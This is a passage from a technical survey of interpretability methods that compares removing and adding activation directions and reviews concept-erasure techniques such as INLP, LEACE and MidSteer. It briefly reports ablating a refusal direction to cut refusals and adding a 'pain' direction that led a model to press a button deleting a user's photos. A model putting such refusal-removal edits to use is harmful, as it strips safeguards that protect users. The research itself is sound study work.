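| About 15.5 | Last token of the entity name | +1.5 points |

On unedited questions, the feature's median value was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. The value of 15.5, near the 95th percentile, had no clear effect (interval −1.2 to 4.2 points). Most of the 46 points disappeared when the researchers edited only one token, and most of the rest disappeared when they also kept the feature at a natural value. The published steering had added a vector about twice as long as the activation. An edit of that size may act through parts of the network that the feature's ordinary variation never affects.

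On matched pairs, this feature scored 0.12 for installation and 0.07 for swap removal. A companion feature for known entities scored 0.05 for installation and 0.20 for swap removal. All four intervals include zero, but they are wide (the interval for the 0.12 score runs from −0.10 to 0.34), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

A separate experiment strengthens the case against the known-entity feature. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly all of that gain, so the information was present at that layer and token. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which indicates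 that this feature did not carry the information.

### One site or every site

To check that natural values can change behaviour at all, Che and Li also tested a refusal direction as a positive control, where they expected an effect. They fitted the direction in Gemma 2 2B on pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation's projection onto this direction to the refusal average, at one token in layer 15, raised refusal by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts. Small edits can therefore change behaviour, even though setting the unknown-entity feature to a natural value failed to do so.

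Removing the direction at the same token had a much smaller effect. Setting the projection to the average for answered prompts lowered refusal by 6 points, and setting it to zero lowered refusal by 5. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points.

Testing only the single token would have suggested that the direction produces refusal but is barely needed for it. The standard method of Arditi and colleagues, which adds the direction at one layer and ablates it everywhere, would have suggested that the same direction in the same model is both necessary and sufficient. A plausible reason is that later layers can use a signal added at one token, while deleting the signal from one token leaves it in all the others. The gains and losses start from different refusal rates, so 29 and 5 are not exactly comparable, but a ninefold change in the effect of removal is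 too large for that to matter much.

The refusal result is a reason for caution about the removal scores of the two entity directions, which were tested at only one token. Llama's score of 0.07 shows that abstention barely depends on the direction at the last token of the entity name in layer 15. Ablating the direction at every layer might well give a higher score.

### Heads whose computation doesn't transfer

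Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads instead of directions and used a more demanding addition test. If a head was needed for adding times together, Quirke checked whether copying its output into a subtraction prompt could make the model add.

The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Mistral chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five kinds of short question, covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first set each head's output to zero to find the heads whose removal harmed answers to one kind of question more than the rest. Quirke then used a simple classifier to test whether the kind of question, or the operation it asked for, could be read from a head's output. Next, Quirke ablated a head and restored its original output, either at the tokens of the prompt or at the tokens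 of the answer, to see where the model needed it. Finally, Quirke carried out the transfer.

Clock times in Qwen were a promising case because ablating the five selected heads made the correct answer about six and a half times less likely and did much less damage to other kinds of question. The leading head, in the first layer, mattered while the model read the prompt. Restoring it at that stage repaired 0.82 of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer repaired 0.06.

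Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. But in a control, copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by even more, 1.338. Irrelevant answers also became more likely. The copied output carried something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

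Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and most of the damage could be repaired at the prompt, but all eight failed to transfer. In five of them, the copied output either lowered the log-probability of the other operation's answer or raised it by at most 0.001. In the other three, the controls changed that log-probability about as much as the real transfer did.

A null result is only informative if the method could have detected a success, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, an average direction for a task computed from worked examples. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, the same vector had no effect, and the success rate stayed at zero. The transfer tests all wrote into prompts with an explicit contrary request, so this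 control worked only in an easier situation than theirs.

The second control tested the harder case, overriding a cue, but in a toy model. Quirke trained a two-layer network three times to add or subtract digits, depending on a cue. Only one run produced a compact representation of the operation in the residual stream. In that run, adding a direction made the network follow the opposite operation 94 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent. The best random direction reached 33 per cent. This shows that an addition can override a cue in principle, but not that copying the output of an attention head in a real model could do the same. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the heads contain no transferable operation.

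Quirke also tested a residual-stream direction in Qwen on expressions such as (a + b) × c. The direction separated inner addition from inner subtraction very reliably, but adding it produced the answer for the other operation in none of the 32 trials each way. The 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 11 per cent. A second form, (a + b) + c, gave the same result. For the multiplication form, adding the direction hardly changed the output in one of the two cases, so the null result in that case is weaker evidence.

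The evidence is fairly thin. The transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, each type had only 25 questions, and most of the head results have no confidence intervals. The two tests are also less evenly matched than Che and Li's. Ablation counts as successful if the correct answer becomes less likely for any reason, whereas transfer counts only if one particular wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one.

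### Stopping one answer and producing another

That imbalance is clear when researchers try to replace one answer with another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes experiments that suppress the features behind a model's original answer and amplify those for a target answer. In the most common outcome, the original answer disappeared but the target did not appear.

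Random features suppressed the original answer about as often as features chosen for their meaning, but they rarely produced the target. On the set of prompts where random features did best, they produced it 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for the chosen features. The paper's explanation is that disrupting the path to an answer is enough to lose it, whatever the removed features encode, but producing an answer requires features that specify it.

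Addition was therefore the more discriminating test in these experiments. The low success rate of addition is partly a matter of difficulty, and the high success rate of suppression is weak evidence about meaning, because edits to random features achieved it too. (The suppression was also stronger than ordinary ablation, since it multiplied each feature's contribution by −2 instead of setting it to zero.)

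*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in models given lesions that impair their language. It tests a direction associated with each lesion. Removing the direction from the intact model changed its answer in all 54 cases. Adding the direction to the impaired model restored normal speech in fewer than one attempt in ten, although this was almost twice the rate for random directions.

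The most lopsided result is that removal succeeded in 54 of 54 cases and addition in less than one in ten, but the edits were far from equal. Removal was applied after every layer, while each addition was applied after only one. Removing random directions also undid the lesions in 22 of 27 attempts on a subset of the cases, so much of removal's effect had little to do with which direction was removed.

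### Where addition did more than removal

Two larger studies found the opposite pattern. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took the average activation on sentences describing painful situations and subtracted the average on control sentences, which described fear, anger, misfortune, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. They then removed from this difference the directions along which activations on the control sentences varied most.

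The addition test used 50 bland prompts about things like putting an object in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". Small additions led the models to write about being trapped or suffocating. Larger ones produced first-person statements of worthlessness and failure, and the largest mostly produced repetition or nonsense. These stages came in the same order in all 25 models, but began at different strengths.

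To ablate the direction, the researchers edited each model's weights so that no layer could write along it, and confirmed that the projection onto it was zero throughout. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated them. In 24 of 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest chat model. It treated the hostility as a joke in 17 of 100 replies after the removal, but in none before it and in none when the researchers removed a random direction instead.

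Even if the direction is sufficient for expressions of distress, this ablation test cannot show whether it is necessary. As Tagliabue and colleagues point out, the unedited models showed no distress that removal could have reduced. The models mostly agreed with the user or stated that an AI has no feelings. Che and Li ran their tests only when the natural difference in behaviour was clearly above zero, a condition this test did not meet. A useful version would need inputs on which the unedited model writes distressed text.

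The random-direction control for addition comes from a different task, in which a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to press one of two buttons. In one comparison, one button deleted a user's poems and family photos and the other did nothing. The model chose deletion 75 per cent of the time with the pain direction added, 13 per cent with random directions of the same length, and 0 per cent without an addition. The researchers later tried 100 more random directions on four such comparisons, and at most five matched the pain direction on any one comparison.

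On five buttons that were also said to relieve pain, though, 22 of the 100 random directions did as well as the pain direction or better. When the pain direction was added at half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unedited model, and at one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first. Adding the direction clearly has a specific effect, but only within a narrow range.

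The persona features from Gemma 3 4B in *Many Are My Names* are the other case where addition did more than ablation, although the study gives no figures for its preliminary ablation check. One feature was active in about 4 per cent of ordinary assistant replies but in every requested story. Steering by adding this feature made the writing more literary and the characters fuller, while subtracting it brought back the assistant's usual manner, often with a remark introducing the story.

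Subtraction succeeded where ablation had usually failed, but it was a far larger edit. The researchers added or subtracted twice each feature's peak activation at every token, whereas ablation removes only the activation present, which on most tokens is much less than the peak.

They also kept only features for which steering had a consistent effect, so the final collection doesn't measure how often steering works. The filter was not very strict, since between 20 and 36 of 50 random directions per layer passed it. The effects themselves are better evidence than the pass rate. Most of the random directions that passed had no coherent effect across different kinds of prompt, and none made a character start behaving like the assistant, as certain features did.

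### A large model where both edits worked

Removal and addition agreed in one case in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested the model on requests with a slightly unkind or inappropriate premise. On 42 of 100 requests, the model asked a clarifying question instead of doing the task, which the paper calls a derail. The direction removed and added is the mean activation before a derail minus the mean before any other response, both measured at layer 40 on the last token of the prompt.

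The study added multiples of this direction at layer 40 on 50 requests that it had not used to compute the direction.

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Addition raised the derail rate from 40 per cent in the unedited model to 86 per cent. The study's summary gives the increase as 0 to 86 per cent, but 0 per cent is the rate under the strongest subtraction. At its strongest, addition was also a very large edit compared with the activations at that layer, which have a median length of 12.1.

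At smaller, equal strengths, subtraction had a larger effect than addition. Subtracting three units lowered the rate by 24 percentage points, while adding three units raised it by 10. The effect of subtraction was also larger in log-odds, at about 1.25 compared with 0.41 for addition. These figures are imprecise because each of the 50 requests counts for 2 percentage points, but they suggest that two edits can both work and still have effects of quite different sizes.

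Ablation also worked, and nearly all the changes it made were reductions. On the first half of the data, 14 requests stopped producing a derail and 2 started. On the second half, 18 stopped and none started. The study reports a random-direction control for ablation but none for addition. The missing control matters because large random pushes often passed the filter in the persona study, although the steady rise from −12 to 12 would be surprising if the push merely disrupted the model.

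### How common each pattern is

Nobody has measured how often removal and addition disagree across a representative set of behaviours. Che and Li's matched tests cover two entity directions, two SAE features and one set of grammar features, in three models with at most 8 billion parameters. Removal had the clearly stronger effect for one entity direction, and addition did for the other. These two results show that both patterns occur, but they are too few to show which is more common.

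In the less even comparisons, the more common disagreement was that removal succeeded and addition failed. This happened with 54 lesions and eight heads or sets of heads, and it was the most common outcome of the attempts to replace answers. But those experiments made it easier for removal to succeed. They counted almost any disruption as a success for removal but required a specific output from addition, and the lesion experiments also applied removal at many more layers than addition. The count therefore probably overstates how often a model depends on a representation that could not produce the behaviour by itself.

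The evidence for the reverse pattern also has weaknesses. The pain study covers 25 models but only one behaviour, and that behaviour was absent from the start in the ablation test. The persona study reports no ablation figures. Llama's abstention direction is the best example of addition outperforming removal, because Che and Li measured both effects on the same 400 pairs.

Agreement may be common for directions that researchers choose to publish. All 13 models in Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment showed agreement, but their directions had been selected for succeeding in both tests. The grammar features and the derail direction were not selected this way, and they add two more behaviours. A researcher with a new direction therefore has little basis for predicting one result from the other, and has to run both tests.

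## What does erasing a concept show about whether the model uses it?

After one direction is ablated, a model may still read the same concept from others, so a behaviour that survives may depend on those. Concept erasure is more thorough because it edits activations until no classifier of a given kind, usually linear, can tell whether the concept is present. Even if a behaviour then disappears, the model may not have been using the concept. Erasure can also succeed by the classifier test without changing the behaviour.

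### Removing one probe after another

The best-known early method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. A linear probe uses only the projection on its vector w, so ablating w makes that probe useless. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so INLP repeats the edit:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the current activations.
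2. Ablate the probe's direction from every activation. (A probe for a concept with k classes has k vectors, and all of them go.)
3. Train a new probe on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing the commonest class.

INLP was first tried on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent single words. A linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100 per cent accuracy, and 35 rounds of INLP reduced that accuracy to 49.3 per cent.

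Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned erasure into a test of what a model uses, working with BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the activations after the last layer, then counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main version, the input included the word itself, so the task was close to copying, and the unedited model was right 94 per cent of the time.

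| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
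| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is the random-direction control. The damage from erasing a property counts as evidence only if it exceeds the damage from removing the same number of directions chosen at random. Part of speech passes this test easily, but phrase boundaries fail it, even though a probe read them far more accurately than the 59 per cent or so expected from guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six points are too few to show much more than that one can be high when the other is low.

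Erasing part of speech also caused the kind of errors we would expect if BERT used it to predict words. Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and looked at 12,700 positions that held determiners, conjunctions or punctuation. BERT predicted a noun or verb at 200 of them before the erasure and at 3,982 after it. In one sentence it predicted "rotate" in place of "and". General disruption would not obviously produce that pattern.

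### An example with two coordinates

INLP removes so many directions because the direction that best predicts a concept is generally not the one whose removal hides it. A small example shows why. Let an activation have two entries,

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where s is the concept (+1 when present, −1 when absent, equally often) and n is independent noise with mean zero. The best linear probe computes x₁ − x₂, which is exactly s, so its direction is (1, −1). The mean activation with the concept is (1, 0) and without it (−1, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0).

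| Edit | What remains | With s = 1 and n = 3, starting from (4, 3) | Can a linear probe still read s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the probe direction (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | (3.5, 3.5) | Yes |
| Ablate the mean difference (1, 0) | (0, n) | (0, 3) | No |
| LEACE, described below | (n, n) | (3, 3) | No |

Ablating the probe direction makes the two entries equal, so the original probe no longer works. But each entry still contains s/2, which a new probe can detect despite the noise. A second round of INLP would remove the direction (1, 1), leaving (0, 0), which erases n along with the concept. Ablating the mean difference removes s in one step, but also removes the copy of n in x₁. The third edit subtracts s from x₁ and changes nothing else.

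Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved the general point for linear regression. INLP removes the vector of the best regressor, but the one direction that needs to be removed is the covariance between the activations and the concept. For classification they proposed R-LACE, a game in which one player trains a linear probe for the concept and the other chooses a fixed, small number of directions to remove so that even the best probe does as badly as possible.

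In BERT's activations for short biographies, removing a single direction with R-LACE cut a gender probe's accuracy from 99.3 to 52.5 per cent, about the rate for guessing. Removing INLP's first direction left the probe at 99.0 per cent, and INLP needed about 100 rounds to match R-LACE. Those rounds also lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1 to 71.9 per cent, whereas R-LACE lowered it only to 78.9.

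Mean projection is even simpler because it removes only the differences between class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one projection can be enough to erase a concept linearly. A concept is linearly erased when no linear predictor of it achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including those normally used to train probes. *LEACE* proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

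A linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. If all the classes share a mean, the average output is therefore the same for each of them. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so a constant predictor does at least as well. To prove the converse, suppose a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Then the slope of the loss at that guess must be zero with respect to every weight, and working out those slopes shows that the class means are equal.

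Many edits make the means equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest average squared change:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in all directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after that rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula reduces to

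h' = h − a(h)r, where a(h) = w·(h − μ) / (w·r) and w = Σ⁻¹r.

r is the difference between the class means, as before, and w is the vector of the best least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses the probe's direction to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and the mean difference to take it out. In the two-coordinate example, w points along (1, −1) and reads off s, and the edit subtracts s along (1, 0). Plain ablation uses one direction for both jobs.

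### Erasing at every layer

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at only one layer. Applying INLP at every layer doesn't solve this, because the accumulated damage turns the model's output into gibberish. LEACE removes few enough directions that it can be applied at every layer, a procedure the *LEACE* paper calls concept scrubbing. The edits have to be fitted and applied one layer at a time, in order, because edits fitted to the unedited model would not match the activations that earlier edits produce.

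The paper scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models and measured how well they still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
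| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older method that, like LEACE, guarantees linear erasure, but it doesn't correct for correlations between features. Both methods hide part of speech from linear classifiers, but LLaMA 7B's loss rises by 1.04 bits with LEACE and 2.55 bits with SAL. The increase in loss therefore can't measure how much the model relies on part of speech. At best, the smaller increase gives a tighter upper limit on that reliance.

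The paper presents its results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That seems reasonable for LLaMA, but the Pythia results are harder to interpret that way, because three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a rule that ignores context and uses only word frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequency, so the edit must also have disrupted something else in those three models.

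### What the two controls can rule out

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with the gentler methods. The table gives word accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent in the unedited model.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
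| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

The estimated importance of dependency labels falls from 85 percentage points with INLP to 7 with LEACE. Nearly all of the INLP effect was collateral damage, or at least can't be distinguished from it. The remaining 7 points are more convincing evidence that the model uses the labels, because the random control has almost no effect with LEACE.

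With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than erasing the property for two of the three properties. This is partly because of the number of directions removed. BERT's activations have 768 entries, and INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels. Those directions must overlap, so they can leave some of the space intact, but 779 random directions will almost certainly cover all of it. The control therefore compared losing nearly everything with losing everything, which could not have shown that any property was important.

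When only a few directions are erased, the control has the opposite weakness. A random direction carries, on average, 1/768 of an activation's squared length, so 12 of them carry 1.6 per cent. The 12 directions for coarse part of speech may carry a good deal more. Passing the control therefore shows that the damage did not come merely from removing 12 directions, but it could still have come from removing so much of the activation. A stricter control would erase an unrelated concept that accounts for as much of the activation.

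A second control in amnesic probing restores the erased information. The researchers attach a new vector for the correct label to each edited activation, then retrain the step that turns activations into words. After LEACE or mean projection, accuracy returned to 96.6 to 96.8 per cent for all three properties. After INLP, it reached only 87.1 per cent for dependency labels, so INLP had removed more than the label information.

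Like the rescue experiment that Zou and colleagues later proposed, this one follows removal with addition. But the added vectors are new and the output step has learned to use them, so the result shows only that the label can make up for the loss. It doesn't test whether the model's own representation of part of speech would be enough. Elazar and colleagues also point out that explicit labels can compensate for unrelated information that the erasure removed.

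### Hidden from linear probes and still in use

Making the mean activation the same with and without a concept prevents only linear predictors from detecting the concept. Suppose one entry of an activation is 3 or −3 when a concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, with both signs equally likely in each case. Both means are zero, so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. But the entry's absolute value still shows whether the concept is present, and an MLP layer can easily compute it.

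In practice, linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a concept. After INLP reduced linear classifiers' accuracy on word embeddings to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0 per cent of the time. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90 per cent. A language model also processes its representations nonlinearly. If its behaviour survives linear erasure, it may never have used the concept, or it may still be using a trace that linear probes can't detect.

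Later layers can make an erased concept readable by a linear probe again. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. The probes' accuracy was 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below its usual level. When they erased it from one of the later layers, accuracy was 16.6 to 46.4 points below. Likely sources of the recovered information are nonlinear traces of the concept and BERT's special marker tokens, which the edit skipped.

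*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers by matching the whole distribution of activations across classes, not just the means. In practice this matching did not ensure equal means, so the method first runs a version of LEACE to equalise them. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

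An unchanged behaviour can also mean that the erasure came too late. Erasing information about phrase boundaries after BERT's last layer did no harm when the word was visible, and lowered the score by only about one point when it was masked. With the word masked, erasure did the most damage at the fifth to seventh layers, though the losses were small there too. The model had probably finished using this information by the last layer.

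### Correlated concepts that go with the target

A changed behaviour is no safer as evidence, because erasure may have removed something that merely accompanies the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes gave weight to other features even in a setting made as favourable as possible to learning only the concept's own. The two-coordinate example shows one reason. x₂ has no information about s, but the best probe weights it as heavily as x₁ because subtracting it cancels the noise. An edit along the probe's direction therefore changes x₂ as well.

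LEACE avoids that particular error but not correlation itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a limit that applies to any edit. Let Z be the concept to erase and W a correlated label that the model needs for its task. Suppose that within each value of W the activations have the same mean whatever Z is, and call these means m₁ for W = 1 and m₀ for W = 0. If W = 1 in 80 per cent of cases with the concept and 20 per cent of cases without it, the overall means of the two Z groups are

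0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀.

The mean representations for the two values of Z differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Linear erasure of Z requires these means to be equal, so m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear probe can predict W either. An edit that erases Z over the whole dataset must therefore destroy the linear signal for W or leave Z readable among cases with the same W.

One test used chest X-rays, where W was a diagnosis of collapsed lung and Z was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear predictions of the diagnosis got worse. A classifier that relied only on signs of the disease could therefore lose accuracy when the tube was erased, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used the tube. The experiments used image models, but the proof doesn't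 depend on where the activations come from.

He and colleagues also partly remedy this by equalising the means separately within each value of W, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The method needs labels for both properties, so researchers must guess in advance which correlated concept matters. Like ordinary LEACE, it guarantees equal means only on the sample used to fit it.

Researchers can at least measure the spillover. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define the interference of concept i with concept j as

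1 − (readability of j after erasing i) / (readability of j before),

where readability is a probe's improvement over a constant guess. If erasing i lowers the readability of j from 0.5 to 0.2, the interference is 0.6.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to measure an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes another property). They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). No method did well on both measures at every layer. INLP and R-LACE were far less reliable than edits that switched the subject between singular and plural, and the more reliable edits changed the model's choice of verb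 more.

The scoring may somewhat underrate erasure. It counts a removal as complete only if the probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural. If the edited activations all landed on the plural side, the probe would classify every sentence as plural with high confidence. The edit would then get a low score, even though the probe could no longer tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

### How general damage imitates dependence

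In the two-coordinate example, removal can also stop a behaviour that addition barely affects. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever x₁ exceeds 5, and the noise n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so it varies far more than s. The behaviour occurs on 34 per cent of inputs with the concept and 27 per cent of those without it.

Ablating the mean difference sets x₁ to zero, and the behaviour never occurs. Adding the full mean difference to an input without the concept raises the rate of the behaviour from 27 to 34 per cent. This 7-point increase is the concept's whole natural effect, so the concept has little influence on the behaviour. Ablation has a much larger effect because it also removes n from x₁, the entry that controls the behaviour. LEACE, which removes only s, lowers the rate from 34 to 31 per cent. A researcher who had only the ablation and addition results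 might wrongly report that the concept is necessary for the behaviour but far from sufficient.

When removing a representation breaks a behaviour but adding it doesn't produce that behaviour, the removal may have taken out more than the concept. This is worth ruling out before theorising about how the model encodes the concept. Repeating the removal with LEACE is an easy but incomplete check, because LEACE minimises the change in the activations, and even a small change there can have a large effect on the output.

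### Erasure has no target

Even if an erasure works cleanly and the behaviour stops, the edit doesn't show how to start the behaviour, because the class means can be made equal at any value. Class means of 10 and 2 could both become 2, 10 or 500, and a linear probe would fail in each case. LEACE moves both to the overall mean because that requires the least change. As with mean ablation, their final value therefore depends on the mix of examples in the sample.

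Ravfogel and colleagues ran R-LACE on photographs of faces to stop a linear classifier from telling who was wearing glasses. The method put something like sunglasses on everyone, which made the concept unreadable because it was present in every image.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, make the corresponding point about toxic text. Losing the ability to distinguish toxic from harmless text would not steer a model toward harmless text, and might even make it write more toxic text. They argue this without testing it, since their toxicity experiments don't include an erasure method. The goal is instead to move the toxic activations and leave the harmless ones where they are.

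That extra condition turns erasure into steering. Singh and colleagues keep LEACE's requirement that the class means be equal but allow only one class to change. The edit with the smallest average squared change is then to add the difference between the means to every activation in that class:

h' = h + (μ_target − μ_source).

To shift a group's average by some vector, its members must move by at least that vector's length on average, and moving each of them by exactly that vector achieves that minimum. Activation addition does this when it uses a difference-in-means vector at its natural length, as Arditi and colleagues did to produce refusals. Erasure and addition meet the same condition on the means but differ in which activations they may move.

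### Edits that set a target

Matching the means leaves other differences between the classes in place, such as how widely each one spreads. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit that matches the covariances too. In one dimension it is

h' = μ_target + (σ_target / σ_source)(h − μ_source),

where σ is a class's standard deviation. With more dimensions, a matrix takes the place of the ratio.

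They applied both edits to the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large while it generated text. There was no label for whether the model was about to produce toxic text, so they edited an activation only when it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. Toxic completions fell from 25 per cent to 16 per cent with the mean shift and to 9 per cent with covariance matching, with some loss of fluency. Several existing methods reduced toxicity further, the best to 2 per cent, but they need fine-tuning or extra gradient computations.

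On the biographies, the researchers measured how unequally a classifier recognised the professions of men and women. With activations from Llama 2 7B, this gap was 0.143 before any edit, 0.133 after LEACE, 0.139 after the mean shift and 0.085 after covariance matching. The mean shift did about as well as LEACE, as expected, since both make the group means equal. Most of the improvement from covariance matching came from changing information that remains when the means are equal.

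These edits require deciding which activations belong to the source class. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, avoid that decision by applying a single affine map to all activations. They first prove that ablating the mean difference is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. The two-coordinate activations break the second condition because x₁ and x₂ share n, which is why the two edits gave (0, n) and (n, n).

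They then change what the edit must achieve. LEACE makes the covariance between the activations and a concept zero. Their first alternative reverses its sign, which amounts to subtracting the concept twice, h' = h − 2a(h)r. In the example this gives (n − s, n), so that activations with the concept look like activations without it and the reverse. Their main method, MidSteer, gives the source concept the covariance that a chosen target concept had. For one source and one target it reduces to

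h' = h − a(h)c₁ + a(h)c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels, and a(h) is LEACE's reading of how much of the source is present, with c₁ in place of r. The edit takes out that amount of the source and puts in the same amount of the target. If the target is a label that never varies, c₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. Erasure is thus the special case of steering in which the last term is missing.

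The formula works as expected in an image generator. Gaintseva and colleagues used three methods to turn horses into motorcycles, and all three succeeded on prompts for a horse. On prompts for a motorcycle, MidSteer left the motorcycles unchanged, but the two symmetric methods, doubled ablation and doubled LEACE, turned them into horses.

The target term was less effective in a language model, where the edit weakened the source behaviour without measurably strengthening the intended replacement. In a test of replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. This was the best result of the three methods, but it required five times the strength that the theory prescribes. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, the same as without any edit, and neither of the other methods raised it.

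## What happens when a behaviour depends on several representations at once?

Removing a representation and adding it can give different results even if both edits are clean and equal in size, because a behaviour may need two representations together or only one of the two.

### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as logic gates. They use "noising" for swap removal applied to a whole component, and "denoising" for the corresponding installation. In an AND circuit, noising either part breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one part doesn't restore it because the other is still missing. In an OR circuit, denoising either part restores the behaviour, but noising only one part doesn't break it because the other still produces it.

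Suppose a and b are each 1 when its representation is present and 0 when it is absent, and y is the strength of the behaviour.

| (a, b) | AND: y = max(0, a + b − 1.5) | OR: y = min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, removing a from (1, 1) ends the behaviour, and adding 1 to a at (0, 0) does nothing. Adding 2 gives y = 0.5, the same output as at (1, 1), but a never equals 2 on an ordinary input. A large added vector can compensate for a missing representation, so producing the behaviour this way doesn't show that a alone normally produces it. If the circuit multiplied its inputs instead (y = ab), no value of a would produce the behaviour while b was zero.

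In the OR circuit, removing a from (1, 1) leaves y at 1, and adding 1 to a at (0, 0) produces the whole behaviour. Only removing a and b together shows that the behaviour depends on them.

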